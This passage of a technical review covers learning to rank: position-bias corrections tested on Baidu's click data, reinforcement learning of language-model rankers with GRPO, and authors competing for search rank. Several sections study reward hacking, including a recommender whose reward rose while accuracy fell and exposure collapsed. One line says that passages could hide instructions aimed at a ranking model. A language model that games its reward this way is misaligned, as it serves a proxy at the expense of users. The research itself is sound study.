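The old ranker, or logging policy, determines how often each item appears in each position, and so how much each combination counts in the training loss. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke show that this weighting isn't a problem for a correct model. If the model can match the click rate of every combination, its error is zero everywhere and the weights make no difference, provided the model is also identifiable.

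When a model can't match every click rate, the old ranker determines which of its estimates are wrong. Suppose a camping shop sells cheap and expensive tents that are otherwise alike. The cheap ones have a relevance of 0.6 and the expensive ones 0.4. The old ranker uses price and puts the cheap tents first and the expensive ones third, where 40 per cent of people look. Their click rates are therefore 0.60 and 0.16. A new model that has no data on price treats the tents as equally relevant and attributes the whole difference in click rates to position. It estimates an examination probability of 0.16 / 0.60 = 0.27 for third place instead of 0.4. With this estimate, Q's relevance comes out as 0.9 instead of 0.6.

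Their remedy is to weight each display by 1 divided by how often the old ranker put that item in that position. Suppose the shop swaps the tents in a randomly chosen tenth of searches. Without weights, the estimate for third place is 0.29, still much too low. With weights, the rare displays of an expensive tent in first place count as much as the common displays of a cheap one. The average click rates become 0.50 in first place and 0.20 in third, which gives the correct estimate of 0.4. These weights apply to displays with and without clicks and correct for which items appeared where, whereas inverse propensity weighting corrects for how many people looked.

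Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke tested this by simulating a million searches with queries and documents from Microsoft's Web30K. The simulated users clicked exactly as a two-tower model assumes. The old ranker was strong, and in some runs it showed results in random order for a share of the searches.

- A model with a separate relevance score for every query and document failed when the old ranker never varied its order. Every amount of random ordering they tried was enough to fix it.
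- Models that worked from features recovered the correct position effect even without any random ordering, as long as they were of the right form.
- The researchers also made three models wrong on purpose. One used straight-line relationships where the true ones were curved. Another had only 100 of the 136 features that the old ranker used. For the third, the old ranker sorted by the experts' own labels, which no model could predict fully from the features. All three misestimated the effect of position, and the error grew as the old ranker's order became less random. It was just as large when the old ranker put the worst documents first, so the cause is uneven exposure and not the quality of the ranking.

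The weights removed the old ranker's influence as long as there was some random ordering. The estimates were then the same regardless of the amount of random ordering, although a smaller error remained because the models were still wrong. Without any random ordering, the weights had no effect, because a document that never appears in second place has no displays there to weight.

The third wrong model also explains much of the original alarm. Earlier simulations had sorted documents by expert labels to imitate a strong ranker, which in effect gave the old ranker information that the new model lacked. When Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke replaced the labels with a ranker trained on the same features, most of the decline disappeared. Real rankers often use information that a later model lacks, such as undocumented business rules, so the danger is real even if the simulations exaggerated it. The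 remedy is less proven, because Hager and colleagues calculated the weights by counting displays, which is easy in a simulation with many repeated queries. They say that practical use would need better estimates and less noise.

### The Baidu experiments

Researchers have tested most corrections on simulated clicks, which usually follow the same click model that the correction assumes. Baidu's public data set allows a harder test, with 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022 and a separate set of queries for which experts graded documents from 0 to 4. In the paper that introduced the data set, none of four standard corrections produced a ranker clearly better than one trained on raw clicks.

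Hager and colleagues repeated the work because they doubted the original set-up. They found that ranking the graded documents at random gave a DCG@10 of about 6.69, higher than any of the published rankers. Over a fifth of the documents were placeholders with no useful text, such as a dash for a title. The original test of inverse propensity weighting also used examination probabilities from a software library rather than ones estimated for Baidu.

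They removed the placeholders and trained six language models from scratch to predict clicks from the query and the document's title and summary. Training each model on 512 million documents took about 46 hours on four graphics processors. The table gives DCG@10 on the 6,985 expert-graded queries that remained. DCG has no fixed maximum, so the figures are meaningful only relative to one another.

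| Correction for position | Loss for one document at a time | Loss for the whole list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.251 | 8.478 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 6.296 | 7.450 |
| Two-tower model | 7.456 | not tested |
| Dual learning | not tested | 7.802 |

The best model had no correction for position. With the listwise loss, dual learning lowered the score by 8 per cent and inverse propensity weighting by 12 per cent. The two-tower model improved on its uncorrected counterpart. Dual learning scored higher than an uncorrected pointwise model but lower than an uncorrected listwise one, so whether it appears to help depends on the comparison. Hager and colleagues trained one model of each kind with default settings, so some of these differences could be due to chance or to settings that suited some methods better than others.

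The researchers ran a more careful comparison with small neural networks that rerank documents using features calculated in advance. These networks were quick to train, so each method could be tuned and its results averaged over five runs. With features from one of the researchers' own language models, listwise training scored 7.844 without correction, 7.885 with inverse propensity weighting and 7.890 with dual learning. Both gains are statistically significant but tiny. Replacing the pointwise loss with LambdaRank, without any correction, raised the score from 7.546 to 8.233.

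BM25, an old word-matching formula, scored 9.544 with its default settings, higher than every model trained on clicks. Some of the reranking networks took the BM25 score as an input, but the best of these reached only 7.810.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) report a similar result in *THUIR at WSDM Cup 2023 Task 1*, from a competition on the same data. BM25 alone scored 9.42, enough for the top three, while their language model levelled off at about 7.0 however long they trained it to predict clicks. They came second by combining BM25 with other word-matching features, without correcting for position. They suspected a bug in the official code. A bug may partly explain the result, since networks using features from the model Baidu released scored lower than those using features from Hager and colleagues' own model. But Hager and colleagues' newly trained models, built with different code, also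 did worse than BM25.

### Why the corrections did not help

Hager and colleagues reject the simplest explanation, that position has little effect on Baidu's users, because they estimated the effect in four ways and always found that attention falls steeply down the page. The corrected models also predicted clicks better than the uncorrected ones, so they had learned something real about position.

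For the same reason, they think the data could probably separate position from relevance. The agreement between the four estimates is reassuring, but three of them use the same changes of position in the logs. If Baidu moved pages up when users were more likely to want them, those three would share the same error, much as in the example of the tents. The fourth method compares similar documents, and it would have the same error if its measure of similarity left out information that Baidu's ranker used.

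Users may also behave in more complicated ways than the click model allows. Mao, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank*, point out that videos and taller results attract clicks as well. They saw the training loss of position-based corrections swing between 100 and 0.5 from one step to the next. They attribute this to weights based on the wrong click model, though large weights can cause such swings even when the model is right. Hager and colleagues doubt that complex behaviour is the whole explanation, because simple corrections still helped in earlier simulations of more complicated behaviour.

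Another possibility is that Baidu's ranker was already good. Suppose an item with a relevance of 0.6 is in first place and one with 0.5 is in third. Their click rates are 0.60 and 0.20, which exaggerate the difference in relevance but keep the right order. If most of the old order was right, a correction had little to repair and could still add noise. Hager and colleagues observed that the methods with the best scores tended to agree closely with Baidu's original order, which fits this account. Mao and colleagues suggest instead that Baidu had already corrected for position, so doing it again adds nothing. That seems less convincing, because correcting a ranker's training doesn't stop people from clicking on the top result, and the new clicks still show a strong effect of position.

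The test documents also differ from the training documents. The clicks come from the top ten results, nearly all of which are probably on the right subject, while the graded documents come from the top 1,000 candidates, which probably include many off-topic pages. A model trained on clicks therefore has few off-topic pages to learn from, and BM25's word matching is a good way to reject them. This could explain much of BM25's lead. The test is also harder because only 12.7 per cent of the graded queries appeared in the training data for the small networks.

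Finally, users and experts may prefer different pages. A user may click on a page because of an earlier search or personal circumstances, while an expert grades the text against the query. If they disagree enough, a model can get better at predicting what users want without scoring higher with experts. This fits the finding that corrections improved click prediction but not ranking. They can't disagree completely, though, because Yu and colleagues' click-trained ranker did well by human judgement on Baidu's most common queries.

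Mismatched documents and disagreement between users and experts can explain why models trained on clicks lost to BM25. A strong original ranker can explain why corrections made so little difference to the small networks. None of these explains why the same corrections made the listwise language models so much worse, and Hager and colleagues say that this needs further study. Noisy weights are a plausible cause, but showing this would require repeated runs with different clipping.

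### Studies that report gains

Mao and colleagues extended the correction to the type and height of each result. Their method searches the data for cause-and-effect links between these features, the relevance score and clicks. It then reweights the data to break the link between relevance and presentation, and trains the ranker only on the part of the click that relevance explains. On Baidu's expert grades it reached a DCG@10 of 6.410, compared with 6.170 without correction and 6.236 for dual learning. All three are below the 6.69 that Hager and colleagues found for random order on almost the same queries. Mao and colleagues started from the language model that Baidu released, so they may have improved a model that was doing worse than chance. It is unclear whether the method would help a good model.

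Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2026), in *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank*, borrow a technique from economics that doesn't need examination probabilities. It has two stages:

1. A first model predicts from an item's features where the old ranker put it. The residual is the actual position minus the predicted one, so a page with a predicted position of 2 and an actual position of 3 has a residual of 1.
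2. A second model learns to predict clicks from the features and some extra inputs, called control functions. Each of these is the residual multiplied by the difference between one of the item's features and the average of that feature. If the page is 15 words longer than average, the extra input for length is 15 × 1 = 15.

When the second model ranks new items, the system sets the extra inputs to zero. During training, these inputs are meant to absorb the part of the clicks that comes from unexplained differences in position, so that the weights on the ordinary features reflect relevance.

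This works in theory only if the old ranker's positions are harder to predict for some kinds of item than for others, and Islam and colleagues confirmed that this holds in three public data sets. The features must also be unrelated to hidden influences on clicks, and to how strongly hidden influences affect position and clicks together. They argue that both conditions hold because the features exist before the ranking does. This argument seems insufficient, because a product's past click rate also exists before today's ranking but may well depend on a hidden quality, such as an attractive photograph, that also affects today's clicks.

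On simulated clicks, the method recovered most of the ranking quality lost to position bias. With LambdaMART on a smaller version of Microsoft's data, NDCG@10 rose from 0.457 to 0.489, compared with 0.498 for a ranker trained on the true labels. On Istella's data, it rose from 0.740 to 0.766, compared with 0.777 with true labels. A simpler version that uses only the residual stayed competitive, even though the paper's theory implies that it can't remove the bias without further assumptions. The theory may therefore explain less of the gains than the paper suggests.

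Islam and colleagues also report large gains on the Baidu data. The table gives NDCG@10 on expert grades for rankers based on neural networks.

| Method | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.415 |
| Dual learning | 0.434 |
| Two-tower model | 0.502 |
| Regression-based expectation-maximisation | 0.532 |
| Control functions | 0.553 |

With LambdaMART, control functions raised the score from 0.454 to 0.525. These results contradict Hager and colleagues, who found almost no benefit from expectation-maximisation or two-tower models with similar word-matching features. One difference is how the researchers chose settings. Hager and colleagues stopped training when the model stopped improving at predicting clicks, and used expert grades only for the final test. Islam and colleagues chose every method's settings using expert grades from a separate group of queries. This could produce settings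 for a correction that suit the experts. Control functions also had an extra setting to tune, a choice between four ways of transforming the residual.

An operator who has only clicks can't tune a ranker this way. Islam and colleagues propose removing the predicted effect of position from the clicks used for tuning instead. This worked well with LambdaMART on simulated data, scoring 0.490 on Microsoft's data, but they report no test of it on Baidu's clicks and no Baidu scores for BM25 or random order. Since BM25 beat every click-trained ranker in the earlier study, the new results show that control functions beat other ways of learning from Baidu's clicks, but they don't show that learning from those clicks was worthwhile.

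Airbnb, Yandex and YouTube use two-tower models, which suggests that engineers find them practical. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke don't give live results for these services, and adoption alone can't show how much the correction contributes, since companies often change several parts of a ranker at once. A randomised trial could measure that contribution by training the same ranker on the same clicks with and without the position tower and comparing how users respond. It would also avoid relying on experts whose judgements may differ from users'.

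## What do language-model rankers learn when NDCG or a learned score is the reward?

Language models can rank a list by writing it out in order, and engineers can train them to do this with reinforcement learning. The model writes several rankings for the same query, a program or a second model scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring rankings more likely. In some experiments this raised ranking quality modestly. In one experiment the model learned almost nothing, and in another the training led a model to recommend a much narrower range of products.

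### Ranking a list in a prompt

The prompt contains the query and a set of numbered passages, and the model replies with an order such as 3, 1, 2. Reasoning models first write out how the passages relate to the query. Because the passages are part of the prompt, whoever writes a passage could hide instructions to the model in it.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so *ReasonRank* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) ranks 100 passages through a sliding window of 20. The model orders the passages in places 81 to 100, then those in places 71 to 90, and so on up to places 1 to 20, for a total of nine windows. Neighbouring windows overlap by ten places, so the top ten passages of each window go on to the next. A passage that starts in place 95 can finish in the top ten only if the model puts it in the top ten of all nine windows.

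A reasoning model also has to write its reasoning nine times. *QReason* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ReasonRank's reasoning about the same query in different windows and found an average similarity in meaning of more than 90 per cent. Any two texts about one query would score as fairly similar on such a measure, so the figure doesn't show how much of the reasoning is redundant. The paper proposes that one model write the reasoning once per query and a second model use it to order every window without reasoning further. With a second model the same size as the larger ReasonRank, 32 billion parameters, this was about 2.6 times as fast.

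Some language-model rankers score passages instead of writing out an order. In *ERANK*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the model one passage at a time and have it write a whole number from 0 to 10. They chose this scale because reasoning models that answer yes or no tend to put nearly all the probability on one answer, so relevant passages get almost the same score. Switching an existing reasoning model from yes or no to the 0 to 10 scale raised NDCG@10 from 0.208 to 0.232 on BRIGHT, a set of queries that need reasoning as well as word matching.

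### Learning from groups of samples

LambdaRank adjusts item scores, but a model that writes its ranking as text doesn't produce any. It picks tokens (words or parts of words) one at a time, partly at random, and reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of these choices. This requires only the NDCG of each finished ranking, so it works even though NDCG changes in jumps, which block ordinary gradient descent.

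ReasonRank, ERank and QReason all use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of outputs for one prompt, and each output gets a reward. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each output:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four rankings with NDCG@10 values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training makes the fourth output more likely and the other three less likely. Every token in an output gets the same advantage, so if the fourth output reached a good ranking through faulty reasoning, training reinforces that reasoning too.

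GRPO limits how much one update can change the probability of a token. It also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a reference copy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Both slow any change, whether it improves the rankings or exploits a fault in the reward.

### Four ways to reward a ranking

The reward determines which outputs count as better. In a hypothetical window of 20 passages, two are relevant, and the model ranks the passages in three different orders.

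| Places of the relevant passages | Is the first passage relevant? | NDCG@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 11 | Yes | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | No | 0.69 | 1 |
| 9 and 10 | No | 0.36 | 1 |

Rank-R1, a 2025 reranker, uses a reward that depends only on whether the model picks the right passage as the best one. This reward favours the first order, while NDCG@10 favours the second. Recall@10, the share of relevant passages that reach the top ten, rates the second and third equally.

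REARANK, also from 2025, bases its reward on NDCG@10 but counts the relative gain over the order in the prompt:

(new − old) / (best − old)

Here "best" is the highest NDCG the same passages could reach. If that is 1, raising a list from 0.95 to 0.97 gives a reward of 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.40, and raising one from 0.59 to 0.80 gives 0.21 / 0.41 = 0.51. The second improvement in NDCG is about ten times as large, but its reward is only about a quarter larger. Relative gain thus magnifies small changes to lists that were already good. It also magnifies labelling errors, since moving a single mislabelled passage may change NDCG by 0.02.

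GRPO cancels most of the difference between relative gain and plain NDCG. The old and best NDCG values are the same for every order in a group, so relative gain only shifts and rescales the group's NDCG values. GRPO undoes both changes when it computes advantages, because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. A group of two orders with NDCG values of 0.95 and 0.97 gets advantages of −1 and +1 under either reward, and so does a group with 0.59 and 0.80. GRPO therefore magnifies small differences even when the reward is plain NDCG. Relative gain can still affect training if the reward has other parts, such as a bonus for correct formatting, or if the engineer leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

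Liu and colleagues argue that NDCG@10 is the wrong reward for a sliding window. In every window but the last, a passage in place 11 goes no further. An order with the relevant passages in places 9 and 10 would send both on to the next window, but it has an NDCG of only 0.36, against 0.61 for an order that loses one of them. Their reward adds three measures:

NDCG@10 + φ × recall@10 + γ × overlap

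Without the last term, the order that keeps both passages gets a higher reward when φ is above about 0.5. This preference is a mistake in the final window, because the passages will not move up from places 9 and 10 before the user sees them.

The last term rewards the model for how closely its order matches one written by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, so it also rewards copying any mistakes in that order. DeepSeek-R1 also chose which training passages counted as relevant, except for the web-search queries. Liu and colleagues dropped queries for which its order disagreed too much with these choices, which removes inconsistent labels but keeps any mistake that DeepSeek-R1 made in both.

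They tested versions of their smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, on BRIGHT. Supervised training here means learning to copy DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and orders.

| Training | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| None: the first stage's order | 0.3059 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.2869 |
| Supervised training only | 0.3315 |
| Both, with NDCG@10 as the reward | 0.3420 |
| Both, with the three-part reward | 0.3574 |

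With reinforcement learning alone, the model ranked worse than the retriever whose results it was reordering, presumably because it produced too few good orderings for training to reinforce. After supervised training, using NDCG@10 as the reward added about 0.01, and the recall and imitation terms together added another 0.015. The test didn't separate these two terms, so it is unclear how much of the 0.015 comes from fixing the window problem.

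ERank scores passages one at a time, but its reward depends on the whole list. In training, the model scores each passage several times, and a program sorts all the scores for a query together. Suppose passage A is relevant, B and C are not, and the model scores each one twice. A gets 8 and 6, B gets 7 and 3, and C gets 2 both times. A's scores rank first and third, so their rewards depend on 1/1 and 1/3. B's 7 gets a large penalty because it is above A's 6. The other scores for B and C are below both of A's, so their rewards depend on how close they are to the scores the model gave before reinforcement learning. This keeps the scale from drifting.

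GRPO then compares A's two outputs only with each other, because each passage has its own prompt. The output that gave A an 8 gets an advantage of +1, and the one that gave it a 6 gets −1. The model learns to score A higher because of where B's scores lie, although it never reads the two passages together. Once deployed, it can score all the passages in parallel, which a sliding window can't do.

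### When every sample earns the same reward

If all the outputs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026), in *RE3RANK*, measured how often this happens in a system with two language models. A generator reads the question and 50 passages and writes reasoning about them. A scorer then reads the same text plus the reasoning, and the system ranks the passages by how much attention the scorer gives each one while processing the reasoning. Attention is a set of weights inside the model that determine how strongly one piece of text influences the processing of another.

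The reinforcement-learning test used a scorer that had already been trained and frozen. The generator's reward was the NDCG@10 of the ranking that the scorer produced from its reasoning. In 73 per cent of groups of eight, all eight pieces of reasoning earned the same reward, mainly because most questions were too easy. The average reward was already 0.920, and picking the best of eight samples would have raised it by only 0.019. Ties are also more likely because two pieces of reasoning can produce different attention weights but leave the passages in the same order.

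Yan and colleagues then kept only the 6,633 training questions with a reward below 0.9, which cut the share of tied groups to 18 per cent. The generator's reward still stayed around 0.60 over 200 updates, even as it moved steadily away from its starting point. PPO, an older method that evaluates each output with a separately trained model instead of comparing it with a group, did no better. On nine test sets, the average NDCG@10 was 0.8183 before reinforcement learning, 0.8177 after GRPO and 0.8190 after PPO.

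So ties can't be the whole explanation. Yan and colleagues suggest that the frozen scorer had been trained to handle only the original generator's style, and that reasoning which helps with one question may not show the model how to write better reasoning for the next. They didn't test either idea separately. On the harder questions, the best of eight samples averaged only 0.684, which suggests that the scorer often limited the result. The reward never rose, so this experiment found no reward hacking.

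Training both models together worked slightly better, with an NDCG@10 of 0.8223. This method estimates how a small change to each word of the reasoning would affect a smooth ranking loss, so it provides a training signal even when the ranking stays the same.

Another of their tests suggests that reasoning trained this way works partly by steering attention. They replaced the reasoning with one sentence unrelated to the question, repeated to match the original length. Recall@3, the share of relevant passages in the top three, was 0.767 with the real reasoning, 0.745 with this filler, and 0.722 with no added text, only the question in its usual place. Reasoning about a different question gave 0.708, so the content matters, but the text may not explain why one passage ranked above another.

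### When another model supplies the reward

The reward for a generator or a rewriter often depends on a second, fixed model, and training may produce outputs that this particular model happens to favour. An author who trains a language model to write pages that a ranker scores highly does this on purpose. In QReason, the trained model rewrites the query, and a fixed reranker uses the rewritten query to order the passages. The first part of the reward is the NDCG@10 of that order. Zhang and colleagues write that this alone "may cause the rewriter to overfit" to the reranker, so they add a second part, for which a judge model checks how many of the known relevant passages fit the rewritten query.

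| Rewards used in reinforcement learning | NDCG@10 on BRIGHT |
|---|---|
| None, supervised training only | 0.3350 |
| NDCG@10 only | 0.3385 |
| Judge's check only | 0.3390 |
| Both | 0.3518 |

Both parts together clearly did better than either alone. But these figures don't show that the rewriter trained only on NDCG had overfitted to its reranker. It scored slightly higher than the version without reinforcement learning, whereas a harmful exploit should have lowered its score. A direct test would try each version with several unfamiliar rerankers. If the NDCG-only rewriter helped only the reranker it was trained with, that would be evidence of overfitting. The complete system improved all three general-purpose rerankers tested, but the paper doesn't report the same comparison for the version without the judge.

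Measuring reward hacking requires stronger evidence: the reward must rise while an independent measure of the real goal stays flat or falls. Research on recommender systems comes closer. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier systems that tried collaborative filtering, which predicts what someone will want from the histories of many users, as a reward. MiniOneRec became less accurate, and its developers suspected reward hacking. In ReRe, the reward rose while accuracy fell. Neither study established which part of the score was at fault.

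### Exposure collapse in a recommender

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with half a billion parameters, to recommend products based on a user's previous ones. They used Amazon reviews from Beauty (7,819 products and 15,750 test users) and Sports (10,052 products and 19,679 test users). The model first learned to predict the next product in each user's history. It then went through 400 rounds of GRPO, generating 16 recommendations per prompt, with rewards from a frozen collaborative-filtering model called SASRec.

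They measure accuracy as the share of users whose actual next product is in the top ten. On Beauty, this share fell from 0.0851 to 0.0843, a difference of about 13 users that could easily be chance. But the number of different products in first place, counted over all users, fell 36 per cent, from 1,317 to 837, and an engineer who watched only this measure of accuracy would have missed that. Li and colleagues call a fall of at least 30 per cent "exposure collapse".

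The average also does not show that accuracy fell from 0.0346 to 0.0315 for users whose next product was moderately popular. The losses were larger on Sports, where the number of different products ranked first fell from 840 to 169. Overall accuracy there fell from 0.0473 to 0.0418, and accuracy for users whose next product was moderately popular fell by more than half.

SASRec itself doesn't recommend the same few products to everyone. When it ranked the Beauty products directly, it put 3,407 different ones in first place. Reinforcement learning as such wasn't the cause either, because random rewards left the count almost unchanged at 1,313. To find what in the scores caused the collapse, Li and colleagues split each one into two parts:

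score = product's average over all users + this user's difference from that average

Suppose a popular shampoo has an average score of 9 and a razor has an average of 4. For a user who buys shaving products, the shampoo scores 9.5 and the razor 7. The razor suits this user unusually well, scoring 3 points above its average compared with 0.5 for the shampoo, but the shampoo still earns the higher reward. Because the shampoo also averages 9 across users, the model can raise its reward by recommending it more often without using anyone's history.

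GRPO doesn't correct this because it subtracts the same group average from both rewards (8.25 if these are the only two recommendations), which leaves the shampoo 2.5 points ahead. Li and colleagues propose per-item centring, which subtracts each product's own average instead, so the rewards become 0.5 for the shampoo and 3 for the razor. They estimated the averages once, from 4,000 past histories, and left SASRec unchanged. A second version, standardisation, also divides by how much the product's score varies between users, so that products with widely varying scores don't produce the largest rewards.

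The table gives accuracy and the number of different products in first place, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward | Beauty: accuracy | Beauty: products | Sports: accuracy | Sports: products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.0851 | 1,317 | 0.0473 | 840 |
| Full score | 0.0843 | 837 | 0.0418 | 169 |
| Product average only | 0.0318 | 32 | 0.0306 | 15 |
| Centred score | 0.0813 | 1,830 | 0.0433 | 699 |
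| Standardised score | 0.0818 | 1,915 | 0.0464 | 1,652 |
| Exact match with the next product | 0.0876 | 1,659 | 0.0495 | 788 |

Li and colleagues changed the suspected part of the reward, which gives much better evidence than a conjecture about overfitting. When they doubled the product average, the Beauty count fell to 358, and each step that removed more of the average raised the count. They did not work out how much of the original collapse the product average explains, so other parts of the score may also contribute.

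On Beauty, centring reduced accuracy to 0.0813, which means about 60 fewer users had their next product in the top ten than before reinforcement learning, and about 47 fewer than with the full score. Both losses are statistically significant. Standardisation produced better results than the full score for users whose next product was moderately popular, but worse results for those whose next product was very popular. On Sports, both corrections improved on the full score, but neither fully recovered the accuracy the model had before reinforcement learning.

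An operator may not need the complete correction. On Beauty, removing half of the product average gave 1,349 different products and an accuracy of 0.0850, both almost exactly the starting values. A penalty for popular products did about as well on that dataset. Increasing GRPO's penalty for diverging from the reference model tenfold barely helped, giving only 847 different products.

The last row of the table shows an even simpler reward, which checks whether a recommendation matches the user's actual next product and takes some account of rank. It gave the highest accuracy on both data sets and avoided the collapse, though the comparison isn't quite fair because its training used a higher learning rate. SASRec was also a weak teacher on Beauty, where its accuracy was 0.0695, well below the language model's before reinforcement learning. Collaborative-filtering scores appeal to engineers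 because they can grade recommendations that don't match the one recorded purchase, but in these tests that extra detail often didn't improve accuracy.

The collapse recurred when Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other collaborative-filtering models as scorers and with a different code for each product. The count fell in all 16 combinations. On Beauty it also fell for two other language models, even though their accuracy rose slightly. The largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger recommenders. The tests also used old purchase records instead of live users. A wider range of recommendations isn't necessarily better, and a shopper might have liked many of the products that the test counted as wrong.

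### The order of candidates in the prompt

A model that reads a whole list can favour a passage because of its place in the prompt. Training may encourage this, because candidates often enter the prompt in the order chosen by the first stage. Relevant ones therefore tend to come early, and a model that mostly copies that order gets a fairly high NDCG. GRPO doesn't penalise copying as such, because every output in a group responds to the same prompt, with the candidates in the same order.

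A sliding window makes the starting order matter even if the model has no such preference. A passage that starts in place 5 appears in only one window, while one that starts in place 95 must rank in the top ten of nine windows in a row. Suppose the model wrongly leaves a relevant passage out of a window's top ten 5 per cent of the time, independently in each window. A relevant passage then finishes in the overall top ten 95 per cent of the time if it starts in place 5, but only 63 per cent of the time if it starts in place 95. ERank avoids both problems by scoring each passage in a separate prompt.

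Shuffling the candidates during training would remove the reward for favouring early places, but it would also hide whatever useful information the first stage's order contains. An operator could instead run the finished model on several shuffled copies of a list and average the results, which requires one more run per copy. An evaluator must rank the same candidates in several orders and compare the outputs to find out how much a model depends on the order. Yan and colleagues presented the 50 candidates in the first stage's order in both training and testing, so their main scores don't separate skill at ranking from reliance on that order.

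They did measure sensitivity to the text after the candidates in the prompt. When they repeated the question there until it was as long as a typical piece of reasoning, an untrained scorer's recall@3 fell from 0.720 to 0.640, while the trained scorer's went from 0.753 to 0.756, a difference that could be chance. Training on ranking can therefore make a model much less sensitive to irrelevant changes in a prompt. It may not make the model less sensitive to the order of candidates, because if they always appear in the first stage's order during training, nothing teaches the model to ignore that order.

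## How do authors and sellers change their content to rank higher?

Authors who want to rank higher tend to copy what already ranks well, because they can read the top-ranked page but usually can't see how the ranker works. On social feeds, they can also gain from tricks such as sensational headlines. Many authors now edit their pages so that AI assistants will cite them, but the gains so far have been smaller and less reliable than early reports suggested.

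### Competitive search as a repeated game

In competitive search, authors repeatedly revise their documents to rank higher for a query. *CSP* (2025), which presents a simulator for these contests, describes rounds in which every author revises a document, then learns the new ranking and can read the competing documents. Research on these contests mostly concerns white-hat edits rather than black-hat edits, such as spam, which can harm search. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) defines white-hat edits as those that neither degrade a document nor harm search in other ways.

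Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, model the contest for a single query as a repeated game:

- The players are the authors.
- In each round, every author publishes one document out of those that would convey what the author wants to say.
- An author gets 1 for first place and 0 for any other place, minus a small cost that grows with the size of the edit.
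- Authors know all earlier documents and rankings, but not the ranker's formula.

The authors also assume that the ranker is single-peaked, meaning that a scale such as length has one best value and the score falls on either side of it. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) points out that repeating the query's words can work this way, because repetition raises a page's score until the ranker's quality measures start to penalise it.

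Suppose three documents are at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 on such a scale, and the one at 0.6 wins. The peak must then be between 0.2 and 0.9, because 0.6 beat both. The winning author has no reason to change anything. The smallest edit that gives a losing author a chance of winning moves the document just inside that range, so one might move from 0.2 to 0.3 and the other from 0.9 to 0.8. The next ranking narrows the range further.

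In an equilibrium, no author can do better by changing only their own strategy. The usual kind, Nash equilibrium, assumes that authors know the payoffs or can at least assign probabilities to them, but these authors know too little about the ranker to do either. Raifer and colleagues therefore use minmax regret equilibrium. An author's regret is the difference between the payoff they got and the best payoff they could have got had they known the formula. In this equilibrium, every author keeps their largest possible regret as small as the other authors' strategies allow. Raifer and colleagues prove that this equilibrium always exists in their game, and that authors reach it by moving to the nearest document that could be the peak. This move brings every loser's next document closer to the last winner's.

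The proof covers one query and a single-peaked ranker, but the most effective rankers aren't single-peaked. Raifer and colleagues therefore also held contests between students on a course, who didn't know the ranker or the features it used. The students gradually made their documents more like earlier winners. A few measures of how a document had changed, especially relative to earlier winners, predicted with high accuracy whether it would rank first next.

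*Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) found a similar pattern among web pages. Pages that rose to first place for a query had become more like pages that previously ranked highly for it. Page authors may have been copying earlier winners, but rankers also tend to give similar pages similar scores, so a page that came to resemble an earlier winner by accident would also rise.

Authors who copy high-ranking pages copy the features a ranker rewards by mistake as well as those it rewards correctly. If a ranker wrongly favours long pages, a long page ranks first and other authors lengthen theirs, even if none of them knows that length was the reason.

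### When ranking by relevance reduces variety

Search engines usually rank pages by how likely each one is to be relevant. This gives users the best results if the collection of pages is fixed and one page's relevance doesn't depend on the others. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) shows that this method can fail to give the best results when authors respond to the ranking.

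In a hypothetical example, two authors each have a ten-paragraph page about bicycle repair, with nine paragraphs on punctures and one on a rare hub gear. Punctures account for 90 per cent of searches and the hub gear for the other 10 per cent. The search engine sends each searcher to the page with more paragraphs on the subject and splits ties evenly. Either author can replace the hub-gear paragraph with a tenth one on punctures.

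| First author | Second author | First author's share of searches | Second author's share | Searches without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the paragraph | Keeps it | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Replaces it | Keeps it | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Replaces it | Replaces it | 45% | 45% | 10% |

Each author does better by replacing the paragraph, whatever the other does. When both replace it, nobody can find anything about the hub gear, and both authors get fewer visitors than if both had kept it. NDCG calculated on the remaining pages would not show the loss.

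Some randomness in the ranking can prevent this. Suppose the engine chooses at random between the two pages for puncture searches, since a page with nine paragraphs on punctures is nearly as good as one with ten. An author who keeps the hub-gear paragraph while the other replaces it now gets half the puncture searches, which are 45 per cent of all searches, and all the hub-gear searches, which are another 10 per cent. Replacing the paragraph no longer attracts more searches, so both authors keep it.

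Ben Basat and colleagues find that ranking by relevance is still best for users when each document covers one topic and every author writes equally well about all topics. Other ranking methods can be better when authors write better about some topics than others, or when documents cover several topics. In some of these cases, a partly random ranker gives users more total benefit. Much of the analysis assumes only two authors, who know how often people search for each topic, but it shows that training a ranker on a fixed collection, as the methods in earlier sections do, ignores how the ranker will affect what authors write once it is in use.

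### Language models trained to win

Authors can have a language model rewrite their content. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained language models to win ranking contests and compared them with models that were only given a prompt describing recent rankings. They used four open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. They used 90 per cent of 500 web-search queries for training and the other 10 per cent for testing.

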